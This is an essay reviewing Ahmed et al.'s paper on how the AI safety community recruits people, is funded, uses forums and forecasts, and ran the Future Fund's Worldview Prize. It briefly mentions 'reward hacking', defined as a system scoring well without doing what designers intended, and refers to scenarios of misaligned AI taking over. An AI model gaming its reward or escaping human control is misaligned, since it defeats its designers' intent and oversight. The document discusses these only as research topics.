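# Ahmed et al. on field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety

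## The paper, its question and its method

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is a research paper about the people who work to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence. Its authors, Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang, did the research as colleagues at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. It appeared on 14 April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the open-access internet research journal *First Monday*. "Field-building" means deliberately enlarging a research field by recruiting, training and paying people, and giving them somewhere to publish.

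Ahmed and colleagues argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". They argue that this community keeps itself going because the ways it recruits people and produces knowledge reinforce each other. Their research question is which social, intellectual and organisational practices the community uses to develop and maintain itself.

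In their introduction, Ahmed et al. invent a student to illustrate the loop between recruitment and research papers. An American undergraduate in computer science joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about machines more intelligent than people. The student then finds web forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, and takes a job at a company that builds large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In the evenings, the former student reads safety papers on the community's forums. Recruitment has produced a reader and perhaps a future author of such papers, which give the next undergraduate a reason to join.

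The student is fictional, and the authors claim only that the story approximates a real path. The claim about the loop is also causal, so it is harder to support than the claim that these practices exist. People come to worry about AI for reasons unrelated to forums. Ahmed gave an example in April 2024 on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said that many sceptics on the fringes of these circles suddenly became very concerned when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a release she regards as a marketing stunt. If she's right about the sceptics, part of the community's growth came from outside the loop, and some of it would probably have happened without any career advice.

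### The ideas that brought the community together

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Ahmed said on Overthink that philosophy graduate students at Oxford and Cambridge founded it, and that one of their early ideas was "earning to give", which meant taking the best-paid job you could get and donating a tenth of the income, then gradually more. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined in some other way.

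The three combine into a short argument. If a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and far more people may live in the future than are alive today, then an event that destroys the future is worse than almost any present harm. Lowering its probability even slightly can then look like the best use of a donation. If very capable AI could cause such an event, AI safety becomes the top priority.

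Many people accept only part of this. An effective altruist can reject the emphasis on the far future and pay for deworming tablets in Kenya. Someone who has never thought about distant generations can work on AI safety because they expect AI to kill people who are alive now. Ahmed's spoken summary doesn't separate effective altruism from longtermism, but she also told Overthink that not everyone she had interviewed identified as an effective altruist or believed in longtermism, and that she had met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who said they just liked the community. So when the authors call these ideas "foundational" to the field, it is safest to read that as a description of where the field came from, not of what a given researcher believes.

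As history, the claim has support elsewhere. The authors date the rise of the community to the early 2000s. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) as an existential risk, and describes effective altruism as a heavy influence on what came after. The same account gives a large place to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned the philosophical worry into five technical problems:

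- unwanted side effects
- "reward hacking", where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted
- overseeing a system when human feedback is expensive
- letting a system explore without doing damage
- keeping it reliable when conditions differ from those in training

A researcher can spend a career on any of the five without holding a view about the year 3000.

The definition of existential risk is disputed. Émile Torres, who has a paper in the same special issue, objects to the half about humanity's prospects. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), a podcast interview with several of the issue's contributors, Torres told Hendrix that these prospects amount to one particular utopia of space colonies and re-engineered humans, so humanity staying as it is would count as a catastrophe. Some of the founding literature lends itself to that reading. But Torres also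 grants that many people at AI companies don't share this vision or don't know how close their own views are to it. A person can fear literal extinction without wanting any part of that utopia.

### Epistemic culture and epistemic community

Ahmed et al. write about the epistemic culture of AI safety. An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group produces claims and decides which of them count as knowledge. The term comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina. Her book *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) compares how particle physicists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, and molecular biologists produce knowledge. The physicists put enormous effort into working out their detector's errors, and hundreds of them sign a single paper. The biologists work at separate benches, and when a procedure fails they tend to vary it until it works, without always finding out why it failed.

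An epistemic community is a network of people who share values and methods of producing knowledge, and whose advice can shape policy. Political scientists, especially Peter Haas in 1992, brought the term into use to explain why governments so often follow a particular group of experts on technical and uncertain problems. Ahmed and colleagues follow Schopmans (2022) in defining it as a community with clearly defined shared values and methods of knowledge production.

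The ozone layer illustrates the difference between an epistemic community and an epistemic culture. In the 1980s, a community of atmospheric scientists and officials agreed that certain chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying ozone, and they took that view into treaty negotiations. The scientists' culture included the way they convinced themselves that chlorine was to blame, by flying instruments through polar air and comparing the readings with models. For AI safety, studying the community means asking who belongs, who recruited them and which officials listen to them, while studying the culture means asking whether a forum post, or a forecaster's estimate of the chance of disaster, counts as a reason to believe something.

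Haas defined an epistemic community more strictly than the 2024 paper does. Besides shared values and shared tests of what is true, he required recognised expertise and a common policy project. AI safety fits his definition awkwardly, since Ahmed told Overthink that the community is "very divided" on regulation, with some members wanting to stop AI development until proper safeguards exist and AI companies arguing for self-regulation. The paper's claim that the overlapping groups form one coherent community is therefore easier to defend on its own definition than on Haas's. But the looser definition predicts less, because you can't tell from someone's membership which law they would vote for.

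### How the project began, and what the authors studied

The work started in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. According to the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Ahmed had finished a doctorate at Berkeley that year, with a dissertation on China's social credit system, and moved to Princeton as a postdoctoral researcher. She told Hendrix that throughout graduate school she had noticed people with these interests, a tight-knit group outside the mainstream, and wanted to see how a sudden influx of money would affect them. She remembers asking her co-authors what the study would be worth if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. The answer was that it would show how AI hype cycles work and what people can come to believe because of them. FTX went bankrupt and the fund closed,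 but the community kept growing.

The authors started out thinking they might be documenting a bubble, though this doesn't discredit the paper.

The authors chose four sites at which to observe the community's epistemic culture:

- online community-building, meaning web forums and career advising
- forecasting, where people estimate when AI will reach some ability or how likely it is to cause a disaster
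- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions, in which a sponsor offers money for work on a set problem

Ahmed et al. map the origins of the central ideas, describe each site, and then turn to the community's influence on outsiders and to its critics. They call the result an "initial landscape" and promise a rich description. A preprint had the earlier title *Building the epistemic community of AI safety*, which still appears in the reference list of *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025).

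In their abstract and introduction, Ahmed and colleagues describe an analysis of the AI safety community's landscape. They mention no fieldwork there and do not claim to have done ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long time among the people under study, watching them work and talking with them. Knorr Cetina used ethnography to study epistemic cultures, as did Diana Forsythe, the anthropologist of 1980s and 1990s AI laboratories whom Ahmed names as a model in both her interviews.

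Ahmed and the same four colleagues also had a second project, which is easy to confuse with this one. It concerned the working practices of people in alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals or values that people intend. Ahmed presented unfinished work from both projects at Princeton University's *CITP Seminar* on 19 September 2023. On Overthink, she said that for the alignment project the team asked people what working on alignment even means and how they know they are making progress. Her remark in interviews that most of the people she has interviewed are very earnest may well rest on that project, so it can't serve as evidence for the *First Monday* paper.

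The same caution applies to a later and quite different study, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). Smart, Ahmed and colleagues started from four heavily cited alignment papers, gathered 576 papers that cite them, and read 94 of those against a fixed list of questions. They found that most of the 94 never define what a human value is. This finding concerns the content of one research literature, and its numbers don't apply to the 2024 paper.

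Ahmed told Overthink that the Princeton team began its search for people who do AI safety work with the FTX Future Fund, and that early on it looked at 80,000 Hours, a careers website from the effective altruism movement. These are sensible places to find the community the paper describes, but effective altruism is bound to turn up there. A team that began with researchers who publish robustness papers at machine learning conferences might have met many more people with no tie to the movement, and might have drawn a looser network with the effective altruists as one cluster. The starting point therefore favours the claim of one coherent community, though this doesn't refute the claim.

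The authors acknowledge that they don't explore parallel communities in depth, including the "AI ethics" researchers who concentrate on documented present-day harms. That's a reasonable way to keep the paper to a manageable size, but it limits comparison. Knorr Cetina could identify what was peculiar to physicists because she compared them with biologists. With a single case, it is hard to tell which practices are special to AI safety and which are common among young technical fields. Machine learning researchers outside AI safety also post papers before review and enter competitions, and economists routinely publish forecasts.

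### The special issue and its reviewers

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, both of the research institute Data & Society, edited the special issue. Burrell told Hendrix that she knew of several papers on power in AI that hadn't been published. One was her own, which a conference had rejected but given some useful reviews. She asked around for more, *First Monday* agreed to publish them together, and the contributors then reviewed one another's work.

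The special issue's editors asked authors what feedback their papers had received before, and tried to design a "supportive" form of peer review. Metcalf called this process unusual and said the editors were a little proud of it. He said many earlier reviewers had told authors not to name power, or had found a paper too negative about the community or too generalising about people. Metcalf thought this unfair to empirical work that drew on history and sociology. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argued more broadly that the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Both editors were discussing the papers as a group. Neither said that anyone had rejected the paper by Ahmed and colleagues, or what any earlier reviewers had objected to.

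The circle of contributors was small. The contents list in dblp's *First Monday, Volume 29* has seven papers besides the introduction, and each editor is an author of one of them. Reviewers from such a circle can catch a misused concept or a sociological claim that goes further than its evidence. At least one contributor also had first-hand knowledge of the subject, since Torres spent ten years in the movement, much of it on AI safety, before becoming one of its harshest critics.

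This process is a much weaker check on whether the description is fair. The editors looked for papers that named power as a problem, and the reviewers had written such papers. A sceptical outsider might also call the claim that several groups form one coherent community "too generalising", and the editors had set out to push back against objections of that type. In their account of the process, neither editor mentions a reviewer who works in AI safety.

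Ahmed said on Overthink that members of the AI safety community post work on forums without peer review and build on each other's ideas very quickly. Burrell described the circle she drew on as, perhaps, "the AI ethics community", a label Ahmed declines for herself. That circle has shared values and methods too, and would probably count as an epistemic community under the 2024 paper's definition. This doesn't make the paper wrong, but it means the review process adds little to the paper's evidence. The case therefore has to rest on the forums, forecasts, prizes and papers, much of which anyone can look up.

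## Forums, career advice and funding

Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who goes from a campus group to a job at an AI company. Newcomers still follow this route, but getting that job has become much harder than it is in the story.

### The campus group and its books

Students at the University of Pennsylvania recently revived the campus effective altruism club, and 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) opens at its first general meeting, where people were chatting about their career plans. One club isn't enough to estimate how many people enter the field through campus groups, but this route evidently still exists after FTX's bankruptcy.

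Ahmed told Overthink that many newcomers had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. She said they read blogs and then a small canon of books, made up of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Bostrom explains how a machine pursuing a goal as harmless as making paperclips might destroy people. Ord compares the things that could ruin humanity's prospects this century and ranks badly aligned AI highest. MacAskill argues for longtermism. A student who accepts all three has the full argument for working on AI safety before meeting anyone who does so for a living, and has heard it endorsed mostly by other students.

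*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post by someone who wants this outreach to go well, warns that reading-group members may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may notice that they're confused and believe the conclusions anyway. The post doesn't estimate how often this happens. It also raises the possibility that people can do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters. That seems right for a lot of engineering, but less so for deciding which problems to work on.

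### What forum votes do

LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum covers topics from AI to shrimp welfare. On both, readers vote posts up or down. The total, called karma, appears next to the title and affects how long a post stays on the front page. A vote from someone with a lot of karma can count for more than a newcomer's, so people whose writing the community already likes have extra say over what others read next. Readers can also vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which lets them upvote a good argument for a conclusion they reject.

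The points on LessWrong posts show a newcomer what the community cares about, though not always what is well supported. In the site's list of posts on *AI alignment fieldbuilding*, a July 2024 post arguing that the careers website 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board has 272 points. A post from less than two weeks earlier, titled "2022 AI Alignment Course: 5→37% working on AI safety", has seven. Far more people have an opinion about OpenAI than about whether the field's courses work, even though the courses would seem to matter more to a field that is trying to grow.

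Matt Brooks and two colleagues collected the posts and comments on the Effective Altruism Forum from 2024 and 2025. One of them, Alejandro Botas, had language models grade about a quarter of the posts for the quality of their reasoning and evidence. The grades correlated with the posts' karma, more strongly for more capable models. Botas concludes that the grades track real quality to some extent, but calls karma a flawed proxy for quality and acknowledges that a post's text may reveal its author. The grades may also reflect the preferences of forum users, since the models were trained on much similar writing.

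Attention on the forum is very uneven. Brooks ranked authors by the comments they attract, giving more weight to comments from people who attract many themselves. One prolific author, Vasco Grilo, scored 8.9 times as high as Open Philanthropy, which came 37th despite being one of the movement's largest funders. So large funders don't automatically get attention there, and frequent writing helps a lot.

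The AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, is more selective. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, would-be members must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and one way to do so is to post a lot of excellent alignment work on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The rule probably keeps out many low-quality posts, but it also means that an established professor may have less standing there than a good LessWrong writer with no research position.

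### Career advice and the test of neglectedness

80,000 Hours takes its name from the rough number of hours in a working life. Its advisers rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good would come from solving the problem, tractability is how far extra effort would get you, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem receives already. Multiplied together, they estimate the good that one more person can do:

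good per extra person = (good from solving 1% more of the problem) × (% of the problem solved by a 1% larger workforce) × (% by which one person enlarges the workforce)

Neglectedness, the last factor, falls as a field grows. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. If "a few dozen" means 35, one more person increased the workforce by nearly 3% in 2017 and by 0.1% in 2025. For someone who joined in 2025 to do as much good as someone who joined in 2017, the product of importance and tractability would have had to rise almost thirtyfold.

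Tractability probably rose. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, told McLean for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) that good experimental work had become much easier because the models were much smarter. But the increases don't necessarily cancel out.

Ahmed's objection is less about numbers. She told Overthink that the community used to present AI safety as marginal, with everybody working on ethics and nobody on existential risk. Now that so much money is going into it, she says, "it's not neglected anymore", and she asks what the community will do with its power. This is hard to dispute as a reply to the underdog story, but it is incomplete as a reply to the test, because a problem can receive a lot of money and still have too little for its size. If AI might kill everyone, a thousand people is a small workforce for preventing it.

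Members of the movement have made the same complaint. In June 2024, after a conference in London, JWS wrote in *JWS's Quick takes* that AI safety was clearly no longer neglected within effective altruism, and possibly not outside it either. JWS also thought that people had not made a sufficient case for AI's overwhelming importance. Ben Millwood, another forum member, disputed that AI safety was clearly no longer neglected.

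In 80,000 Hours' *Building the field of AI safety*, "badly neglected" refers only to the work of recruiting people and building infrastructure, which many qualified people pass over in favour of research. That work can be neglected even if Ahmed et al. are right about the field as a whole.

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours shifted its main focus to artificial general intelligence. Brooks's AI-written summary of that month's forum posts links the move to faster progress in AI. The organisation was concentrating further on AI as more people were entering the field. By its own test, this makes sense only if the other two factors had grown enough to compensate. The change also makes an undecided student less likely to hear about other causes, such as malaria. *How avoiding drastic career changes could support EA* raises a related worry, that career organisations "shuttle" newcomers into whichever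 causes the movement currently favours.

The career advice calls themselves may be less directive. In *Sudhanshu Kasewa's Quick takes*, Kasewa reports having advised about 1,400 people for 80,000 Hours, and lists questions about their current job, their motives and how they weigh their own needs against wanting to have an impact. But a good adviser can ask open questions and still work from a job board that lists mostly one kind of job.

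Newcomers also learn which kinds of work earn admiration. *AI safety undervalues founders*, written from inside the field, complains that 80,000 Hours and the surrounding culture celebrate researchers over people who start organisations. It argues that this is because the movement's own founders were largely academics and individual contributors in technology, who admired the lone genius.

### Getting in

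Ahmed told Overthink that this career path could eventually lead to a salary of perhaps $400,000 for alignment work at Anthropic. Many more people now want such jobs than can get them. Young researchers usually enter the field through a programme such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs them with mentors. Transformer reported in late 2025 that applications to MATS had risen roughly twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's. Employers know that someone in the field has already assessed anyone who gets a place.

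Older career changers usually have no such credential. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to join the field and seven with people who run its organisations or recruit for them. One organisation had received 670 applications for a single post. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the professionals had come to feel that carrying on was unsustainable. Unpaid or badly paid entry work favoured people with savings.

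Most of those 18 people came forward because of an earlier article by the same team about hiring, so frustrated applicants may be over-represented. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had got in from those still trying. Five interviewees on the hiring side gave more telling evidence. They described screening candidates' values by asking about events attended, programmes completed and familiarity with the community's vocabulary. These questions can favour a well-connected undergraduate over a lawyer with twenty years' experience.

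*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits Ahmed et al. with noting a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. These accounts of hiring fit that description, whatever the original wording. Convenience is also a reason for the habit. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that someone you already know is "just so much easier", whereas you have to check a stranger from the internet. Almost any employer with 670 applicants would be tempted to favor people they know.

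### The case for deliberate recruitment

Field-builders can answer that nobody else was going to build the field. Until recently, according to the machine learning professor David Krueger, most academics saw alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what you feel about someone trying to recruit you to their religion. US federal agencies have also shown little interest in funding alignment work. A new field has to build the departments, grants and undergraduate courses that bring people into an established science without anyone having to plan it, and AI safety's field-builders believe they have little time.

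80,000 Hours credits much of the growth since 2017 to active recruiting and training, though it grants that some was organic. It argues that an hour of such work can produce many hours of research. In the simplest version of the argument, bringing in one person as good as yourself doubles your impact. 80,000 Hours points to BlueDot Impact, a small team that has helped thousands of people learn about AI safety.

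This counts only if the recruit wouldn't have joined the field anyway, which is hard to establish from the seven-point LessWrong post about the alignment course. The share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%, but people sign up for an alignment course because they are already thinking about such work. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell how much of the rise the course caused.

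*Now what*, a LessWrong post addressed to would-be field-builders, jokingly calls the doubling argument a "pyramid scheme" and points out that if everyone recruited, nobody would do the research. A more pressing problem in 2026 is the shortage of jobs for recruits. When hundreds of people apply for one job, founding an organisation that can employ ten of them achieves far more than recruiting another applicant. The complaint that founders are undervalued therefore looks stronger than the general call for more people.

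### Who pays, and who knows it

Besides running its AI Worldview Prize, the FTX Future Fund supported organisations, research, media and individuals. Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the money paid for "course buyouts", which release computer science professors from teaching for a semester to do research. In her account, the professors saw this as just another grant and didn't look into the ideological project behind it. The fund could therefore direct academic work without persuading the professors of its views, so the grants are weak evidence that they joined a community with shared values.

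The movement still provides money now that the fund is gone. By Transformer's count, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. The recipients include non-profits, universities and individual researchers. A small circle of donors close to effective altruism also pays for much of the training, including MATS. Some funding is public. Ahmed mentioned a grant pool of about $20 million involving the US National Science Foundation.

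Jacob Metcalf gave Hendrix another figure, saying that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits provide $10 million a year for fellowships in Congress. He cited no source, and the total depends on which fellowships he counted. The sum isn't absurd next to Coefficient Giving's spending, but it remains Metcalf's estimate until someone adds up the grant records.

Ahmed complains that people hide these ties. When Ahmed presented the paper at Princeton, Molly Crockett asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure, like the one for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had found "a hard opposite", and that she and her colleagues had seen forum users suggest omitting or playing down a project's link to effective altruism. She didn't say how many users did this. Leaving out a link to a movement is also different from concealing who paid. The Future Fund listed grants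 on its website, and Transformer tells readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. But a policymaker reading a report may not check the funder's website, so it would be better if recipients disclosed the funding themselves.

In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, Gooen discusses a problem that disclosure wouldn't solve. In a hypothetical case, a forum member writes something that annoys an Open Philanthropy staff member, who quietly decides not to fund them, and the forum member never finds out. The possibility alone gives people a reason to be careful, and that reason is stronger when there are fewer funders.

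### One community?

All this is good evidence of a network, because the same books, forums, training programmes and donors recur and people move between the organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has hired from Coefficient Giving, from the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and from 80,000 Hours. But the paper's definition of an epistemic community also requires shared values and methods, and a network can exist without them. Ahmed herself says that not all her interviewees identified with effective altruism, which counts against a strong version of the claim.

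McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and the research organisation FAR AI published the interviews. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development and one supported it. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although the imaginary student ends up working at such a company. McLean concluded that the field was more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer.

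McLean chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, so some of that division comes from the sample. But the sample also limited the range of views, because everyone interviewed at least partly accepted that AI poses an existential risk, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, was available. The counts are minimums, since not every topic came up in every conversation.

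The same interviews support Ahmed et al. on a different point. McLean asked only whether the community had made any big mistakes, and eight of the 17 interviewees said it was too insular. Four thought people deferred too much to a few leading figures. The interviewees are insiders with little reason to exaggerate, and these criticisms are about how members form beliefs, which is closer to the paper's subject than whether members agree about a pause.

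The claim that AI safety is one community is therefore more accurate about its institutions than about its values. Values are probably most uniform among people hired by the field's own organisations, because some of those organisations select for particular values. They probably vary much more among applicants, many of whom now come to AI safety through the news or their work and have never been to a campus meeting.

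## Forecasts and prize competitions

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues count AI forecasting among the mechanisms that develop and transmit the community's ideas, and they describe a culture that "fuses" moral convictions with claims to knowledge. People who disagree about longtermism can still use the same forecast, because the probability of a catastrophe is a factual claim and how much to spend on preventing it is a moral judgement. At a grant-maker such as the FTX Future Fund, the same people estimated the probability and decided how much to spend.

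### How a judgement becomes a number

No AI has ever caused human extinction, so forecasters can't estimate the probability from past cases and use subjective probabilities instead. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (2022), Nick Beckstead, who then worked at the fund, gave a 15% chance that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and either go extinct or lose much of its potential. He meant that he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against this outcome at those odds, with a bet for it risking $15 to win $85. He said the number was not based on a detailed, well-confirmed model.

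Beckstead relied partly on other people's judgements. He found the probabilities in an analysis by Joe Carlsmith reasonable, though perhaps somewhat low overall. His estimate of when AGI would arrive combined several considerations, including a report by Tom Davidson that gave an 8% chance by 2036. He acknowledged citing Open Philanthropy's reports heavily, so one large funder's research helped to set another's priorities. This fits Ahmed et al.'s description of a community that builds on its own work, although Beckstead gave his reasons and anyone could check them.

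Numbers like these are easy to repeat. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at one of his forums on AI for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI causing a catastrophe. Someone who answers 10% may have studied the question for months or not studied it at all.

Some forecasters have earned their authority. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a speculative history of the coming years that turned out basically reasonable, and OpenAI hired him a year later. He later left and founded the AI Futures Project, which records that he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. A good forecasting record is a better reason to listen to someone than a job title, but correctly predicting four years of chatbot development is limited evidence about the risk of extinction.

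According to *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, Beckstead said that the Future Fund made explicit rough calculations for only a "minority" of its grants. The forecasts probably had more influence on which causes the fund considered than on which applicants received grants.

Critics outside the community object to using these probability estimates for policy at all. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but points out that governments have to prioritise and give little attention to some possible threats, such as alien invasion. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, separates risk from uncertainty. The usual distinction is whether the odds are known, as they are to a casino, and a figure of 15% doesn't show whether they are.

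The usual reply is that a government makes a judgement about a danger whether or not it states one. If it spends nothing on the danger, it is acting as though the danger were negligible or impossible to reduce, and an explicit number at least lets people argue about that. This seems right, but it supports publishing a wide range with the reasons for it, and people often quote a single percentage without the range or the reasons.

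### The AI Worldview Prize

The Future Fund announced its prize on 23 September 2022 and gave entrants three months. It offered the largest sums for published analysis that moved its own probabilities past set thresholds:

| Proposition | Fund's position | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control of AGI causes extinction or drastically curtails humanity's potential, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
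| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

"AGI" here roughly meant AI that would transform the world as much as systems able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The fund also offered $200,000 for a new canonical reference on any of the questions or a canonical critique of its position. It promised at least $50,000 to each of the three analyses that most informed its overall perspective, and $15,000 to each of the next few.

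The thresholds were easier to reach by arguing for less danger. In the first row, a sceptic needed to divide the odds by about six to win $1.5 million, while someone arguing for more danger needed to multiply them by 17. The date questions were also easier to win by arguing for a lower probability, and the one about 2100 had no upper threshold.

Still, a sceptic could have won a lot of money without overturning the case for working on AI. The fund put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, so its figure for 2070 had to lie between the two. Multiplying by 15% gives an overall risk of 3% to 9%. If sceptics had won the $500,000 prize in every row, the same calculation would give 0.7% to 2.1%. Beckstead wrote that such changes would significantly alter the fund's thinking, and perhaps they would have. But a longtermist would still consider a 1% chance of losing the whole future an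 enormous risk.

The choice of questions constrained entrants more than the thresholds did. The announcement named two new dangers from advanced AI: loss of control and the concentration of power with whoever has the best systems. The table had a row for loss of control but none for concentration of power or for algorithmic bias, which the fund listed among the serious challenges AI already poses.

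The fund had said it might be focusing on entirely the wrong aspects of the problem, but it asked for arguments that would change its probabilities for particular events. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected at the time that this made it impossible to win by arguing that the fund should look at something else. That is a little overstated, since such an argument might have earned $50,000 for informing the fund's overall perspective. But it couldn't have earned $500,000, so entrants still had more incentive to argue about the fund's chosen probabilities.

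The fund's staff would also decide which entries had changed their minds. Beckstead expected a big winner to first attract a lot of positive attention, or reach the fund through people it trusted, and then persuade the staff once they engaged with it seriously. The staff didn't plan to read every entry, explain individual decisions or hear appeals. As a check, the company Good Judgment would choose a panel of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly withheld one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. Beckstead conceded that superforecasters had shown their skill only on shorter-term questions. One reason he gave for the panel was that entrants might doubt whether people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit that this had been a mistake.

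After FTX's bankruptcy that November, Beckstead wrote that payment now seemed very unlikely, so nobody found out whether the fund would have changed its mind. Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller contest, offering $225,000 for six winning entries and accepting work first posted on or after the day of the original announcement. It had praised the Future Fund's openness to criticism, but it chose different judges and changed how they would pick winners. One commenter on Open Philanthropy's first notice feared that effective altruism was becoming an echo chamber and welcomed the contest as a way to find out.

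Ahmed told Overthink that the bigger names in the field never have to talk about what we stand to lose if they are mistaken. The Future Fund's prize announcement is a counterexample. The fund offered $1.5 million to whoever could show that it was wrong, and Beckstead wrote that its work on AI might be "a misguided sideshow" and that better answers could save it from wasting hundreds of millions of dollars. Sceptics responded, and the Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists Katja Grace's counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk and an essay by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman arguing that AI will change the world without taking it over.

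Some forum members doubted that the contest was a good use of time. In the discussion under *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, one worry was that it would draw people away from generating solutions. One forecaster replied that assigning probabilities helps to weed out inaccurate models of the world, and that estimates of nuclear risk had affected some decisions. These points can both be true, since a field needs some forecasts but probably gains less from another essay on AGI by 2043 once many have been written.

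### Testing the charge of insularity

The community's forecasts disagree with one another. If it only repeated its own views, they should agree, and criticism should come mainly from outside. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In the project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, every author wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

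The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a panel's forecasts for a different milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median superforecaster gave this an 80% chance of happening this century and, if it does, expected it in 2047. The median expert said 2050. Combining the superforecasters' two medians gives very roughly a 40% chance by 2047, which is within the range the AI Futures forecasters give for their own broad milestone before 2028.

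The different definitions explain part of the gap. A single occupation that is hard to automate would delay the institute's milestone, and replacing AI researchers is a much narrower achievement. But beating top experts at virtually all tasks is also very demanding, so the definitions are unlikely to account for twenty years. The panel also answered in April and May, before months of further progress. Although its superforecasters expected slow progress on some questions, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

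Evidence may not settle such disagreements soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, people worried about AI and sceptics looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. The median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points.

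Forecasters tend to move in the same direction at the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks individuals who have published several forecasts. In 2025, only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, moved his AGI forecast earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier, including Kokotajlo. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

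These forecasters may simply have been reacting to the same new models. But the post's author also treats other people's updates as a reason to update, which is sensible for one person and makes the group's agreement less informative. If *n* forecasters make equally large errors and each pair's errors have correlation *r*, their average is about as informative as that of this many independent forecasters:

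effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between forecasts is 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and adding more would never bring the total above two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, but it is unlikely to be zero among people who read each other's blogs.

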